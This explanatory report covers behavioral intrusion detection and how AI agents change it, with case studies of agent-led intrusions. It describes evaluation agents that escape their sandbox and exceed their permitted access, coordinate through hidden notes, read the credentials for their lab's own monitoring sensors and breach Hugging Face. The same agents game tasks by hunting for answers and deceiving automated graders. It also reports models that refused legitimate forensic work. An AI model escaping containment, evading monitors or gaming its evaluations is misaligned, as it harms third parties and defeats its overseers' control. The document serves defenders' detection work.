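# Detecting AI agent intrusions from sequences of behavior

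## How behavioral intrusion detection works and what AI agents change

Intrusion detection means monitoring computers and networks for signs of unauthorized access and the actions that follow it. Most detection tools work in one of two ways. Some look for signatures, which are fixed patterns from past attacks, such as a network address, a string of bytes or the hash of a malicious file (a short fingerprint of its contents). Others use behavioral detection, which examines what processes, accounts and machines do, and in what order. The choice matters more now that AI agents carry out intrusions, because an agent can write new code for each target and choose its next step based on what it finds in the network. The files, commands and route from one intrusion may therefore never occur again.

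Signature matching is old and still widely used. Snort, which Martin Roesch wrote in 1998, compares network traffic with rules that describe known attacks, and Cisco still uses it as the engine of a commercial firewall. *Network Intrusion Detection*, a survey by Feng and Sakurai (2025), reports that signature matching is highly accurate and raises few false alarms on known threats. However, it cannot detect an attack that nobody has recorded, attackers can evade it by encrypting or encoding what they send, and someone must keep writing and testing new signatures. It also handles context badly, so it can miss an attack that runs from scanning to break-in to lateral movement (moving from one compromised machine or account to another) when no single stage looks malicious by itself.

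### One intrusion, two detectors

A web shell is a small program that an intruder places on a web server to run commands there through ordinary web requests. Suppose an intruder uploads one to a company's server. The web server process starts a command shell, the shell reads a file of stored credentials, and the server then connects to an address it has never contacted before.

A signature detector computes the hash of the uploaded file and looks it up in a list. If the intruder has used a well-known web shell without altering it, the match is immediate and close to certain. Any change to the file breaks the match, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at the non-profit organization MITRE, notes that recompiling a program is enough to evade a rule on its hash. *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its Australian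 counterpart, calls signatures unreliable against web shells on the server, because the files are easy to modify, and on the network, because the traffic is often encrypted. Signatures remain useful for finding more copies of a shell that defenders already have.

MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques, which are general types of attacker action that many different commands can carry out. MITRE ATT&CK's *Web Shell Detection via Server Behavior and File Execution Chains* (2025) gives a behavioral rule for this intrusion. The rule matches when an unexpected new file appears in a web directory and the web server process then starts a command shell or script interpreter, regardless of the file's contents. It works because a web server normally serves pages and doesn't need a shell, as Aqua Security's *Illegitimate Shell* explains for a similar rule. A defender could add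 the credential read and the new connection as conditions. Each would reduce false alarms but also give the intruder another way to avoid matching the rule.

Detection here depends mostly on the order of events and how they are connected. Deployment tools create files in web directories every day, backup software reads credential files, and servers contact new addresses whenever a supplier moves its update service. Each of these events can be routine, but a chain linking them is suspicious. Even so, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Definitions* page, precision, the share of alerts that are true, is high for file hashes and can be difficult to achieve for behavior.

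### Telemetry and its blind spots

Both detectors depend on telemetry, the records that a defender collects. Host logs, which come from the operating system or a monitoring program on the machine, record process starts, file changes, scheduled tasks and recent commands. The web shell rule above relies mainly on these logs. They cover only machines with a sensor, and only the layer of the system that the sensor observes. An intruder who controls the machine may also delete them, so the Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection* (2024) advises organizations to forward logs to separate, central storage.

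Network logs from firewalls, routers, web proxies and name servers record which machine contacted which address, when, and how much data passed. They would show the new outbound connection in the example, but usually not which process opened it, and encryption hides the data it carried. Teams easily misjudge such limits. SANS, a security training organization, describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs do not contain.

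Identity logs record logins, changes of privilege and the tickets that give an account access to a service. In a Windows network they come largely from the domain controllers, the servers that check credentials. They are the natural place to look for lateral movement, but they have a large gap because a login with a stolen password looks valid. Cloud logs record requests to create machines, change permissions or read stored data. The record of a virtual machine's creation contains little information about what then ran inside it. When a company rents finished software instead of machines, the provider does most of the logging, as the Australian Signals Directorate points out, and the customer has to arrange access to the logs.

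No single log source covers the whole web shell intrusion, so a sequence detector has to combine several. The US Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) sets the current minimum for US civilian agencies. Their logs must let an investigator determine who was behind an operation, the source and destination of a connection, what data someone accessed and any change of privilege. Agencies must keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year, and must hunt for known indicators and anomalous activity. The memorandum also requires consistently accurate timestamps. Sequence detection depends on these more than hash matching does, because an effect can appear to come before its cause if two machines' clocks differ by a minute. Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026)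 reports a similar warning from the US cybersecurity agency CISA that a connected log source can still be useless if its data arrives late, lacks key details or consists of summaries.

### Three representations of behavior

The simplest representation is a time-ordered sequence of events from one machine, account or session. In the example, the sequence would be "file created, shell started, credential file read, connection opened". A sequence model estimates how likely each event is given the ones before it, and a run of unlikely events raises an alert. According to Feng and Sakurai, neural networks built for sequences are appealing because many attacks unfold over time, and a model of isolated events misses the dependence between stages. But a busy server does many things at once, so adjacent events in its log may be unrelated, and thousands of unrelated lines may separate two steps of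 the same intrusion.

A provenance graph records what acted on what. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and its edges are the timestamped interactions between them, such as system calls (a program's requests to the operating system). The web server process has an edge to the shell, the credential file has one to the shell, and the shell has one to the new address. Unrelated activity is excluded because no edge leads to it, and events stay linked however far apart in time they are, as long as the defender keeps the records. However, *Toward Practical and Usable Provenance-based Intrusion Detection Systems* reports that most leading systems of this type raise alerts containing tens of thousands of nodes or events, far more than an analyst can read.

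An attack graph shows the routes an attacker could take through a network, including those nobody has taken yet. A defender builds it from data on which machines can reach each other, which software has known weaknesses, and which accounts hold rights on which systems. Its edges show what each step makes possible. For example, control of the web server lets an attacker read the credential file, and the credentials let the attacker log in to the database server. Two weak alerts are stronger evidence of an attack when they lie on the same route. But the graph includes only the weaknesses and permissions the defender knows about, and it goes out of date as the network changes.

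### Misuse detection and anomaly detection

Each of these representations can support both misuse detection and anomaly detection. Misuse detection raises an alert when activity fits a model of attacks, while anomaly detection raises one when activity departs from a model of normal activity, called the baseline.

Misuse detection can be based on behavior as well as signatures. The ATT&CK rule for web shells is behavioral, and it is also misuse detection because someone wrote it as a description of an attack. An anomaly detector would reach the same alert without that description. It might learn that this web server process had started only two other programs over several months, and flag the shell because it was a third.

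Misuse detection assumes that future attacks will resemble past ones in the features the model captures. This assumption is fragile when the feature is a hash, but less so when it is a behavior, such as a web server starting a shell, because an intruder who writes entirely new code may still match it. The advantage of this approach is that each alert comes with an explanation, since the rule names the attack it describes.

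Anomaly detection needs no description of the attack, but it assumes that normal activity will continue to resemble past activity, that intrusions will differ from it, and that no intruder was active while the model learned. The first assumption often fails on networks. The Australian Signals Directorate lists anomalies that deserve attention, including logins at unusual hours, an account using a service for the first time, and communication between machines that don't normally communicate, but cautions that any of them could be legitimate. It argues for baselines by citing Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that since 2021 has relied almost exclusively on tools already present in its victims' systems. This approach leaves little for a file signature to match, but the group's use of those tools still differed from normal activity.

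### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Evaluators compare detectors by counting how often their alerts match the events known to belong to an intrusion, and how often they don't. In the made-up example below, a detector examines 10,000 process starts, of which 100 belong to an intrusion.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
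| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

Suppose a detector examines 100 malicious items and 9,900 harmless ones, and raises alerts on 80 of the malicious items and 99 of the harmless ones. Recall is the share of malicious items that raise an alert, here 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that raise one, here 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 179, or about 45%. More than half of the alerts are false even though the false positive rate is only 1%, and precision falls further as intrusions become rarer. A more sensitive setting usually raises recall and lowers precision.

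Recall also depends on whether we count events or intrusions. If all 100 malicious process starts belong to the same intrusion, the detector has a recall of 80% over events and 100% over intrusions, because a single alert can be enough to expose the intruder if somebody reads it. A detector could also miss 80% of malicious events and still catch every intrusion, if each intrusion contained a step that it reliably recognized.

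### What an agent is, and what it changes

An agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reading their results. The software around the model is called its harness. The harness gives the model a goal and a record of events so far, the model replies with a command, the harness runs the command and returns the output, and the cycle repeats. A model without tools is not an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of agents that run on company computers without approval, makes the same distinction and classifies a model client without tools as only a component.

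The same study found that it is difficult to recognize an agent from its behavior. In a small test of 12 agents and 9 benign workloads, rules based on the structure of activity could not distinguish an agent from its harmless counterpart. The study's own detector did better by identifying the AI service behind a program, but failed when it could not identify the service. An intruder's harness may also run outside the victim's network, in which case the victim's telemetry may contain only the effects of its commands. Many organizations run their own agents, so detecting an agent does not prove there is an intrusion. A detector can also catch an intrusion without determining whether a model was behind it.

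A conventional script or worm runs the same playbook on every machine, so one patch or one shared signature can stop all its copies. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) argue that agents break this defense because they adapt at each step. When a script hits an error its author did not foresee, it stops or repeats itself, whereas an agent reads the error message and tries something else. Language models can also vary the code. In 2025, Google documented PROMPTFLUX, malware containing a prompt for a model to rewrite the malware's source code every hour. Rewriting the code defeats a list of known hashes, but it doesn't necessarily change what the program does when it runs.

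Skilled human intruders also adapt, but agents differ from them in speed, cost and how much they can do in parallel. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents to run tailored intrusions against thousands of targets at once, where a human group has to choose a few. The July 2026 intrusion described in Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already involved many thousands of actions at machine speed. Such a pace can reveal an agent. Practitioners interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cited an agent that was active on a code repository platform for 56 hours without a break, which no human could manage. They doubted that this signal would last, since an operator can put an agent on a human schedule.

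### How much can an intrusion vary?

An agent can word a command in countless ways, but the operating system provides a limited number of ways to carry out the action. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) calls each behaviorally distinct way of carrying out a technique an "implementation". For example, an intruder who wants Windows to run a program at a set time can create the task through PowerShell, the schtasks.exe tool, an XML definition or direct changes to the Registry, the system's settings database. Defenders can measure their coverage by counting implementations. If a technique has eight known implementations and the available rules detect two, coverage is 2/8, regardless of how many different commands fall under each. Agents may discover implementations that haven't been catalogued, so the number of known implementations is a minimum.

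Behavioral detection then depends on whether the features a detector uses vary as much as the commands do. For a given goal in a given network, every successful route may have to include certain steps. Those steps may have consequences, such as a new process or a login, that telemetry records however the command is worded. The consequences may also differ enough from normal activity for a defender to pick them out. If all of this holds, a route that nobody has seen before does not make detection much harder.

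These conditions can fail separately. Feffer distinguishes a signal's robustness, which is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid, from its precision, and notes that a robust signal can also be common in harmless activity. A web server starting a shell is a good signal because it is rare, whereas a login to a second machine may be just as necessary to the intruder but happens all the time in normal use. An intruder can also abandon a technique. *Components of a Robust Detection*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, describes this as the most likely way around a rule that captures behavior well, but whether it helps the intruder depends on how many other techniques lead to the same goal. Mittelsteadt and colleagues predict that agents will defeat behavioral detection as well, by staying below its thresholds and blending in with authorized agents. Their prediction is about how closely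 an agent can resemble normal activity, and it doesn't address whether the agent can also avoid the necessary steps or keep their consequences out of the logs.

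## What recorded AI agent intrusions left in the logs

Since late 2025, AI companies and security firms have published accounts of intrusions in which agents did most or all of the work. The most detailed accounts concern Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Both companies have described how they noticed the activity and what the agents did, so their accounts show what a detector had to catch and what people did with its alerts.

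### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, they began looking for the answers online instead of solving the tasks, and guessed that Hugging Face might host the answers. Nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

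Hugging Face published its reconstruction on July 27 as *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's count of about 17,600 recovered actions, grouped into about 6,280 clusters, between July 9 and July 13. The period lasted about four and a half days, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's infrastructure for roughly two and a half of them. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

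| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the sandbox and setting up a channel for commands |
| July 10 | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| July 11 | 7,677 | Moving into Hugging Face's clusters and network |
| July 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and source code |
| July 13 | 1,130 | Taking data, securing continued access and cleaning up |

The agents took more than two fifths of their actions on July 11, a Saturday, averaging one every 11 seconds. That afternoon (UTC) they ran their first command on one of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face. Less than 13 hours later they had administrative access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). By the end they had run code on 41 of the dataset machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, private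 network and messaging system.

Agents in separate evaluation runs carried out this sequence together, leaving notes for one another on an internal OpenAI server that supplies software packages. When one agent found a credential or a working technique, it posted it there and others used it. Hugging Face could not see those notes. Its records could at best contain the effects of the agents' actions, which came from many short-lived sandboxes with no visible link between them.

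The command channel was also hard to recognize by its destination. A script on the compromised machines checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same place. A rule that flags connections to unfamiliar addresses would probably miss this, because these machines routinely handle Hugging Face datasets. The fixed interval might have been a better signal, as might the uploads if the machines normally only read data.

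The script also shows that an improvising intruder can repeat itself. The agents wrote it for this intrusion, so no existing signature would have matched it, but they ran it on one machine after another. A defender who recovered one copy could have searched for the others by hash. The agents also copied techniques from each other's notes.

No detector at Hugging Face could have observed all 17,600 actions in the reconstructed timeline. According to HiddenLayer, a security company, Hugging Face rebuilt the timeline from its own logs and from agent logs recovered on an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Much of the activity on July 9 and 10 took place outside Hugging Face's systems. Testing a detector on the reconstruction would overstate the evidence it would have had, unless the events missing from Hugging Face's telemetry are removed first.

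### What the two companies noticed

Hugging Face found the intrusion through anomaly detection. Its system uses a language model to triage alerts, and Hugging Face says that correlating several signals exposed the compromise. The company has not published those signals, so outsiders can't tell whether any one of them would have been enough.

Hugging Face probably detected the intrusion late. In a disclosure dated Thursday, July 16, it wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday at the earliest. The agents had run their first command there on Saturday and had wide access by early Sunday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. That change would make sense if weekend staffing had delayed the response, though Hugging Face doesn't say it did.

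Hugging Face used analysis agents to process a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstructed the intrusion in hours, rather than the days it would have expected. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards did not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and recommends that other defenders prepare such a model before they need it.

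OpenAI had earlier opportunities to notice the agents, because their activity on its own network began weeks before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What drew attention | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the shared notes and saw forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders of incident response were still unaware of the notes and their significance |
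| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a machine probes others for open services | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| July 5 | Monitoring raised an alert after heavy agent activity had made the package server unavailable | Responders found a compromise at administrator level, took the server offline and revoked credentials; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
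| July 19 | The monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual identity-related calls, meaning requests that concern accounts and permissions | Responders began stopping the evaluations about five and a half hours later and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

### Failures to detect and failures to act

On June 27 somebody read the alert, and the responders connected the port sweep to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server to exchange messages and reach other systems. They had most of the relevant facts, but the run continued. An evaluator who measures recall over intrusions would correctly count this as a success for the detector, because the failure was in the later decision not to stop the run.

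OpenAI does not explain that decision in detail. A plausible reason is that a hacking evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so the alert could be explained innocently. Companies that hire penetration testers or run their own security agents face the same difficulty, because they can know which program caused an alert without knowing whether it stayed within its permitted limits.

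The agents also went undetected when they created two administrator accounts on the package server on the evening of June 26, the day before the port-sweep alert. Responders found evidence of unauthorized administrator access only on July 5, after the server had failed. Creating the accounts was much more serious than the port sweep but less conspicuous, because a new account is a single event.

On July 5 OpenAI acted mainly on the server. It rebuilt the machine, removed a credential that many agents had shared, and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It then resumed the evaluations, and on July 8 the agents reached the internet again by another route. OpenAI lists no alert of its own between July 5 and July 19, a period that covers the entire Hugging Face intrusion. Its network controls did refuse one agent's attempt to connect to the internet on July 9, but the same agent later got out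 by a different path. A detector could look for a refused connection followed by a successful one on another path, provided that records of both events are collected in the same place.

The alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19 led to containment, but the first steps to stop the runs came at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool, and took full control of a host machine. They had time for several further stages of the intrusion, even though five and a half hours would be a quick response to many human intruders. It makes sense to measure a detection system by the time from the first malicious action to containment, as well as by whether an alert occurred.

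Neither company had connected the two incidents by itself. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. The name of OpenAI's package server had also appeared in that investigation.

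OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Under that rule, responders to the June 27 alert would have been expected to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false, assuming that OpenAI had classed it as severe. The company has also expanded its monitoring of the models' written reasoning, and estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so it knew what to look for. Normally, only the organization running an agent can read its reasoning, so a victim has to detect the intrusion from the effects of the agent's actions.

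### Other intrusions by agents

In November 2025, Anthropic described an earlier case. A group it calls GTG-1002, and attributes to the Chinese state, used Anthropic's Claude Code agent against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people approved the main decisions. The group relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools. Anthropic at first overstated the request rate, then corrected its report to say that the agent made thousands of requests, often several per second.

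The model also sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. Trying them on a real system would leave failed logins, which are more useful to a defender than successful ones. But Anthropic detected the campaign by watching how customers used its model and could see only that activity, so the case is good evidence of what an agent can do but weaker evidence of what the victims' logs contained.

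SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes a case from the second quarter of 2026 that Google investigated. An apparently criminal group broke into an organization's cloud systems and assembled several agents there from a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written playbooks. The agents compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, fixing their own errors and changing network addresses without an operator. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate to the systems that received it, and a list of known malicious addresses would have been little help in detecting it. The victim could still have noticed its own machines starting to scan and collect credentials.

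At the time, Google had not seen criminals or spies deploy an attack pipeline that ran entirely without people, but its next quarterly report described one. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers the system, which Google named exploit_agent. It watches for security updates to common software, works out which flaw each update fixes, and attacks systems that have not installed it. The attackers' server held data from French websites in media, entertainment and education. Investigators also found scripts for exploring internal networks, guessing passwords and installing web shells. Google's analysts judged that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave conspicuous traces.

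Several groups of attackers now use ready-made agent software instead of building their own. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) covers intrusions with ARTEX, a framework for automated penetration testing, and similar products. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers attacks with Cairn, which is open source. This may help defenders a little, because intrusions that use the same software may show the same patterns, such as how it records results or tests a connection, even though the agents take different paths.

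Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, has published the broadest set of cases. Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, found that agents used standard tools but left distinctive traces. According to a summary of their work by Faisal (2026), *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, they tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each one, the attackers placed a web shell on a vulnerable web application and then handed the intrusion to an agent. The behavioral rule that flags a web server starting a command shell could detect this starting point, however new the agent's later commands are, as long as the web shell runs its commands that way.

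In one of these campaigns, the agent was active for 140 minutes across two days and ran about 800 unique commands, or roughly 340 per active hour. Averaged over the full two days, the rate was about 17 an hour, which a busy administrator might reach. The rate a detector measures therefore depends on the length of time over which it counts. In another campaign, the agent ran more than 8,000 commands over 12 days, an average of fewer than 30 an hour.

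The tools differed between cases. Porat and Fakterman (2026), in *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure*, found malware built for the campaign, web shells and credential theft. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe agents that breached a company's network within hours. OffSeq's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* reports that the attack took under 10 hours and used more than 50 ATT&CK techniques, including mapping the network, collecting credentials, raising privileges and taking over the victim's AI systems.

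Using so many techniques gives the defender many chances to notice. If each of 50 techniques independently had a 5% chance of raising an alert, the chance of at least one alert would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The true figure could be much lower because real chances are not independent. For example, one machine without a sensor can hide a dozen techniques. The calculation also leaves out the false alerts that would appear alongside the real one. Still, it suggests that a detector can be weak on individual steps and find a long intrusion.

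*Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes an agent that was looking for AI services to use without paying. Symantec's researchers captured its full instructions with a honeypot, a decoy system that attracts attackers so that defenders can study them. This one imitated an unprotected AI service. The instructions listed about 74 tools and allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The honeypot did not run those tools, so Symantec recorded what the agent's makers wanted it to do, not a completed intrusion. None of the techniques was new. Because the agent uses other people's models, the model behind its attacks may also change from one day to the next, which would make the agent harder to identify.

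### What varied and what recurred

The table compares these cases on the features that a detector might use. It includes Symantec's captured agent only as evidence of a design.

| Feature | Pattern | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Varied between cases, partly repeated within them | Special malware in the government Linux campaign and standard tools in other campaigns; one control script on many machines at Hugging Face |
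| Tools | Varied between cases | Open-source frameworks, a coding chatbot with playbooks, and exploit_agent |
| Addresses | Varied within cases | Automatic address changes in the six-hour credential theft; short-lived sandboxes and public web services at Hugging Face |
| Order | Varied between and within cases | Entry through a web shell, a dataset or a cloud system; agents at Hugging Face working in parallel and reusing each other's results |
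| Discovery | Recurred | Port sweeps at OpenAI, cluster mapping at Hugging Face, scanning in the credential theft, and cloud and database mapping in a web shell campaign |
| Credential access | Recurred | Cloud and network credentials at Hugging Face, thousands of credentials in the six-hour theft, and password guessing with exploit_agent's companion scripts |
| New connections | Recurred, but not always to new addresses | Movement between clusters at Hugging Face, with commands passing through its own public site |
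| Retries | Recurred where the accounts give enough detail | Automatic error fixing in the credential theft; refused requests at OpenAI and Hugging Face, some followed by another route |
| High rate | Recurred, usually in bursts | One action every 11 seconds at Hugging Face on July 11, and one command every 10.5 seconds in a web shell campaign |

Signatures and address lists depend on the features that varied, while the features that recurred are types of action. Most of these actions are also common in harmless activity, so their order and connection matter more than any single action, as in the web shell example. Retries may be more distinctive, because ordinary programs usually repeat a failed request unchanged, whereas an agent is more likely to change it after reading the error.

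All of these cases are on record because somebody noticed them, so intruders who stay quiet or deliberately slow down are less likely to be among them. The Hugging Face agents may also have been unusually noisy, since they were trying to pass a test. OpenAI found that they tried to deceive its automated graders but found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. An agent instructed to avoid a security team might behave differently.

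Cases can also be missed after detection, if investigators don't realize that an agent was responsible. Unit 42's agents left section headings and notes of their reasoning in their scripts. Investigators might mistake an agent that left no such text for a skilled human. Both kinds of selection favor fast and careless agents, so the high rate in the table is the pattern least likely to hold for undiscovered intrusions. Discovery and credential access are more likely to hold, because an intruder in an unfamiliar network usually has to learn what is there and get permission to use it. Even these may leave little trace if the intruder arrives with a valid account and already knows where to go.

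## Detecting unusual event sequences

In the recorded intrusions, agents changed their commands and code but kept repeating the same types of action. A detector that uses the order of those actions needs a baseline of normal order and a way to measure departures from it. The oldest such method is also the simplest, and later methods share many of its weaknesses.

### Counting unseen windows

Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, recorded the system calls of privileged programs, which run with more rights than an ordinary user. They expected a program in normal use to make its calls in a limited number of short patterns, and an attack to disrupt those patterns. To build a baseline for the mail program sendmail, they sent 112 test messages through it. These produced over 1.5 million system calls but only about 1,500 patterns, each consisting of two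 calls, in order, and the distance between them.

*Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji, 1998) describes a method that stores whole windows of calls instead of pairs. The method slides a fixed-length window along a normal trace, one call at a time, and stores every distinct window. It then does the same along a new trace and counts the windows that are missing from the store.

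Suppose the window length is 3 and the normal trace is "open, read, mmap, mmap, open, read, close", where mmap maps a file into memory. This trace gives five windows. The test trace "open, read, mmap, open, read, close" gives four:

| Window in the test trace | Also in the normal trace? |
|---|---|
| open, read, mmap | Yes |
| read, mmap, open | No |
| mmap, open, read | Yes |
| open, read, close | Yes |

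One window in four is new, so the mismatch rate is 25%. Every call and every adjacent pair of calls in the test trace also appears in the normal trace. The mismatch occurs only because the test trace has one mmap call between read and open, where the normal trace has two.

Hofmeyr and colleagues also measured how far each new window was from the nearest stored one by counting the positions where they differ. For example, "read, mmap, open" differs from "read, mmap, mmap" in one of three positions. They scored each trace by its largest distance, so that a long stretch of normal activity could not hide a short attack. With windows of ten calls, most of the successful attacks reached a distance of 50 to 70% of the positions, but the decode attack on sendmail reached only 20% in some runs.

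To measure false alarms, researchers traced a printing program on 77 machines at MIT for two weeks. With a baseline of 700 print jobs, about one job in 100 raised a false alarm, which came to about two a day. Doubling the baseline halved the rate. Some of these alarms pointed to real faults, such as a full disk. However, the test included only one kind of attack, and the researchers had set the threshold just low enough to catch it.

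The same study compared MIT's baseline with one from the University of New Mexico for the same program and operating system. Only 141 windows appeared in both, 29% of MIT's baseline and 40% of New Mexico's, so a defender has to collect a baseline locally. Still, both baselines exposed the printing attack through almost the same new windows. This is encouraging for detection in unfamiliar environments, but the attack was a fixed script, and an agent might not repeat its calls so exactly.

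The method ignores the arguments of each call, so reading a password file looks the same as reading a font. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that it is also unlikely to detect an intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses programs normally.

### Why the window length was six

Hofmeyr and colleagues found that they needed windows of at least six calls to detect every attack in their data, and other researchers adopted the number. Tan and Maxion explained the number in *Why 6?* (2002). A window detector can find a new sequence only if the window is at least as long as the shortest part of the trace that never occurred in normal activity. In the example above, that part is "read, mmap, open". A window of two calls misses it because "read, mmap" and "mmap, open" both occur in the normal trace.

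Tan and Maxion tested how window length affects detection by inserting new sequences of two to nine events into artificial data and trying windows of two to fifteen. The detector found a sequence only when the window was at least as long as the sequence. They then searched the original sendmail data and found that a window of six was needed only because of one trace of the decode attack, in which the shortest new sequence was "fork, connect, close, close, connect, open". Every other attack trace they listed contained a new pair of events, so a window of two would have been enough for the rest.

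A defender can't find the right window length from normal data alone, because the new sequences appear only in attacks. Tan and Maxion write that an overlong window uses more computing power without reducing accuracy. This holds for missed attacks, but false alarms can increase because a single unfamiliar call affects every window that contains it. Hofmeyr and colleagues also found that longer windows required more data to build a full baseline. A reasonable compromise is the longest window for which the baseline almost stops growing during the collection period.

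### Predicting the next event

A stored window is either present or absent, however common it was. A probabilistic model instead estimates how likely each event is given the events before it. The score of a sequence is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities:

S = −Σ log₂ P(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n

Here eₜ is the event at position t and n is the number of events. With logarithms to base 2, the score is in bits. An event with a probability of one half adds 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 adds 10 bits.

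The amount of history the model uses matters as much as the window length did. Suppose the model scores the same two traces, leaving out the first event, and uses only one previous event to predict the next. In the normal trace, open is always followed by read, while read and mmap are each followed by two different calls equally often. The test trace then scores 3 bits and the normal trace 4, so the altered trace looks more normal than the original. If the model uses two previous events, the test trace's score is infinite, because "read, mmap" has only ever been followed by another mmap and the probability of open is therefore zero. In practice, models reserve a small probability for unseen events, which keeps the score high but finite.

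Tan and Maxion found that a model of this type detected every sequence they inserted, even when the model's history was shorter than the sequence. They had built those sequences from pieces that were rare in the training data, and a probabilistic model reacts to rare pieces. It has less advantage when an attack combines common pieces in a new order, as in the example.

Sums also grow with length, so a long harmless session can outscore a short intrusion. Suppose a session has 1,000 routine events scoring 0.1 bits each, and an intrusion adds five consecutive events scoring 10 bits each. The total rises from 100 to 150 bits, which a longer normal session could match, and the average per event rises only from 0.1 to about 0.15. But the highest total over any five consecutive events rises from 0.5 to 50 bits. Scoring short stretches and keeping the maximum is therefore usually better.

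The best-known neural version is *DeepLog* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2017), which trained an LSTM, a neural network that carries a memory along a sequence, to predict the next entry in a system log. It first reduced each log message to a template by removing variable parts such as file names and durations. The network then read the most recent templates and assigned a probability to each possible next one. *DeepLog* trained the network on less than 1% of the entries in a distributed file system's logs, all from normal operation, and reported almost 100% accuracy on the rest.

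DeepLog ranks the possible events instead of summing log probabilities. It accepts an event if it is among the model's top g predictions and flags it otherwise. The builder sets g. This rule is easy to apply, but it discards the probabilities themselves. When the model is almost certain of one event, a second-ranked event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 still passes if g is 2 or more. When 50 events are equally likely and g is 10, the detector flags 80% of normal events.

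### Does order add anything?

DeepLog and many of its successors are known for their results on two public datasets, HDFS, which contains logs from the distributed file system of that name, and BGL, which contains logs from a supercomputer. Both datasets record system faults, not intrusions. *A Critical Review of Common Log Data Sets* (Landauer, Skopik and Wurzenberger, 2023) examined six public datasets and concluded that most of the anomalies are not directly related to the order of events and that simple methods can find them.

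The code repository *anomaly detection log datasets* includes results for HDFS after training on about 1% of the normal sessions. The table gives F1, which combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1.

| What the detector checks | F1 on HDFS |
|---|---|
| Event types never seen in training | 0.527 |
| Windows of two events | 0.854 |
| Windows of three events | 0.877 |
| How often each event type occurs, ignoring order | 0.956 |

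Counting may do better because it ignores harmless differences in order. The three most common normal sessions contain exactly the same events and differ only in where one event falls among three others at the start, probably because tasks run in parallel. A detector that counts events treats the three as identical, while a window detector has to learn each arrangement separately. Many faulty sessions, by contrast, stop after two events, which changes the counts as much as the order.

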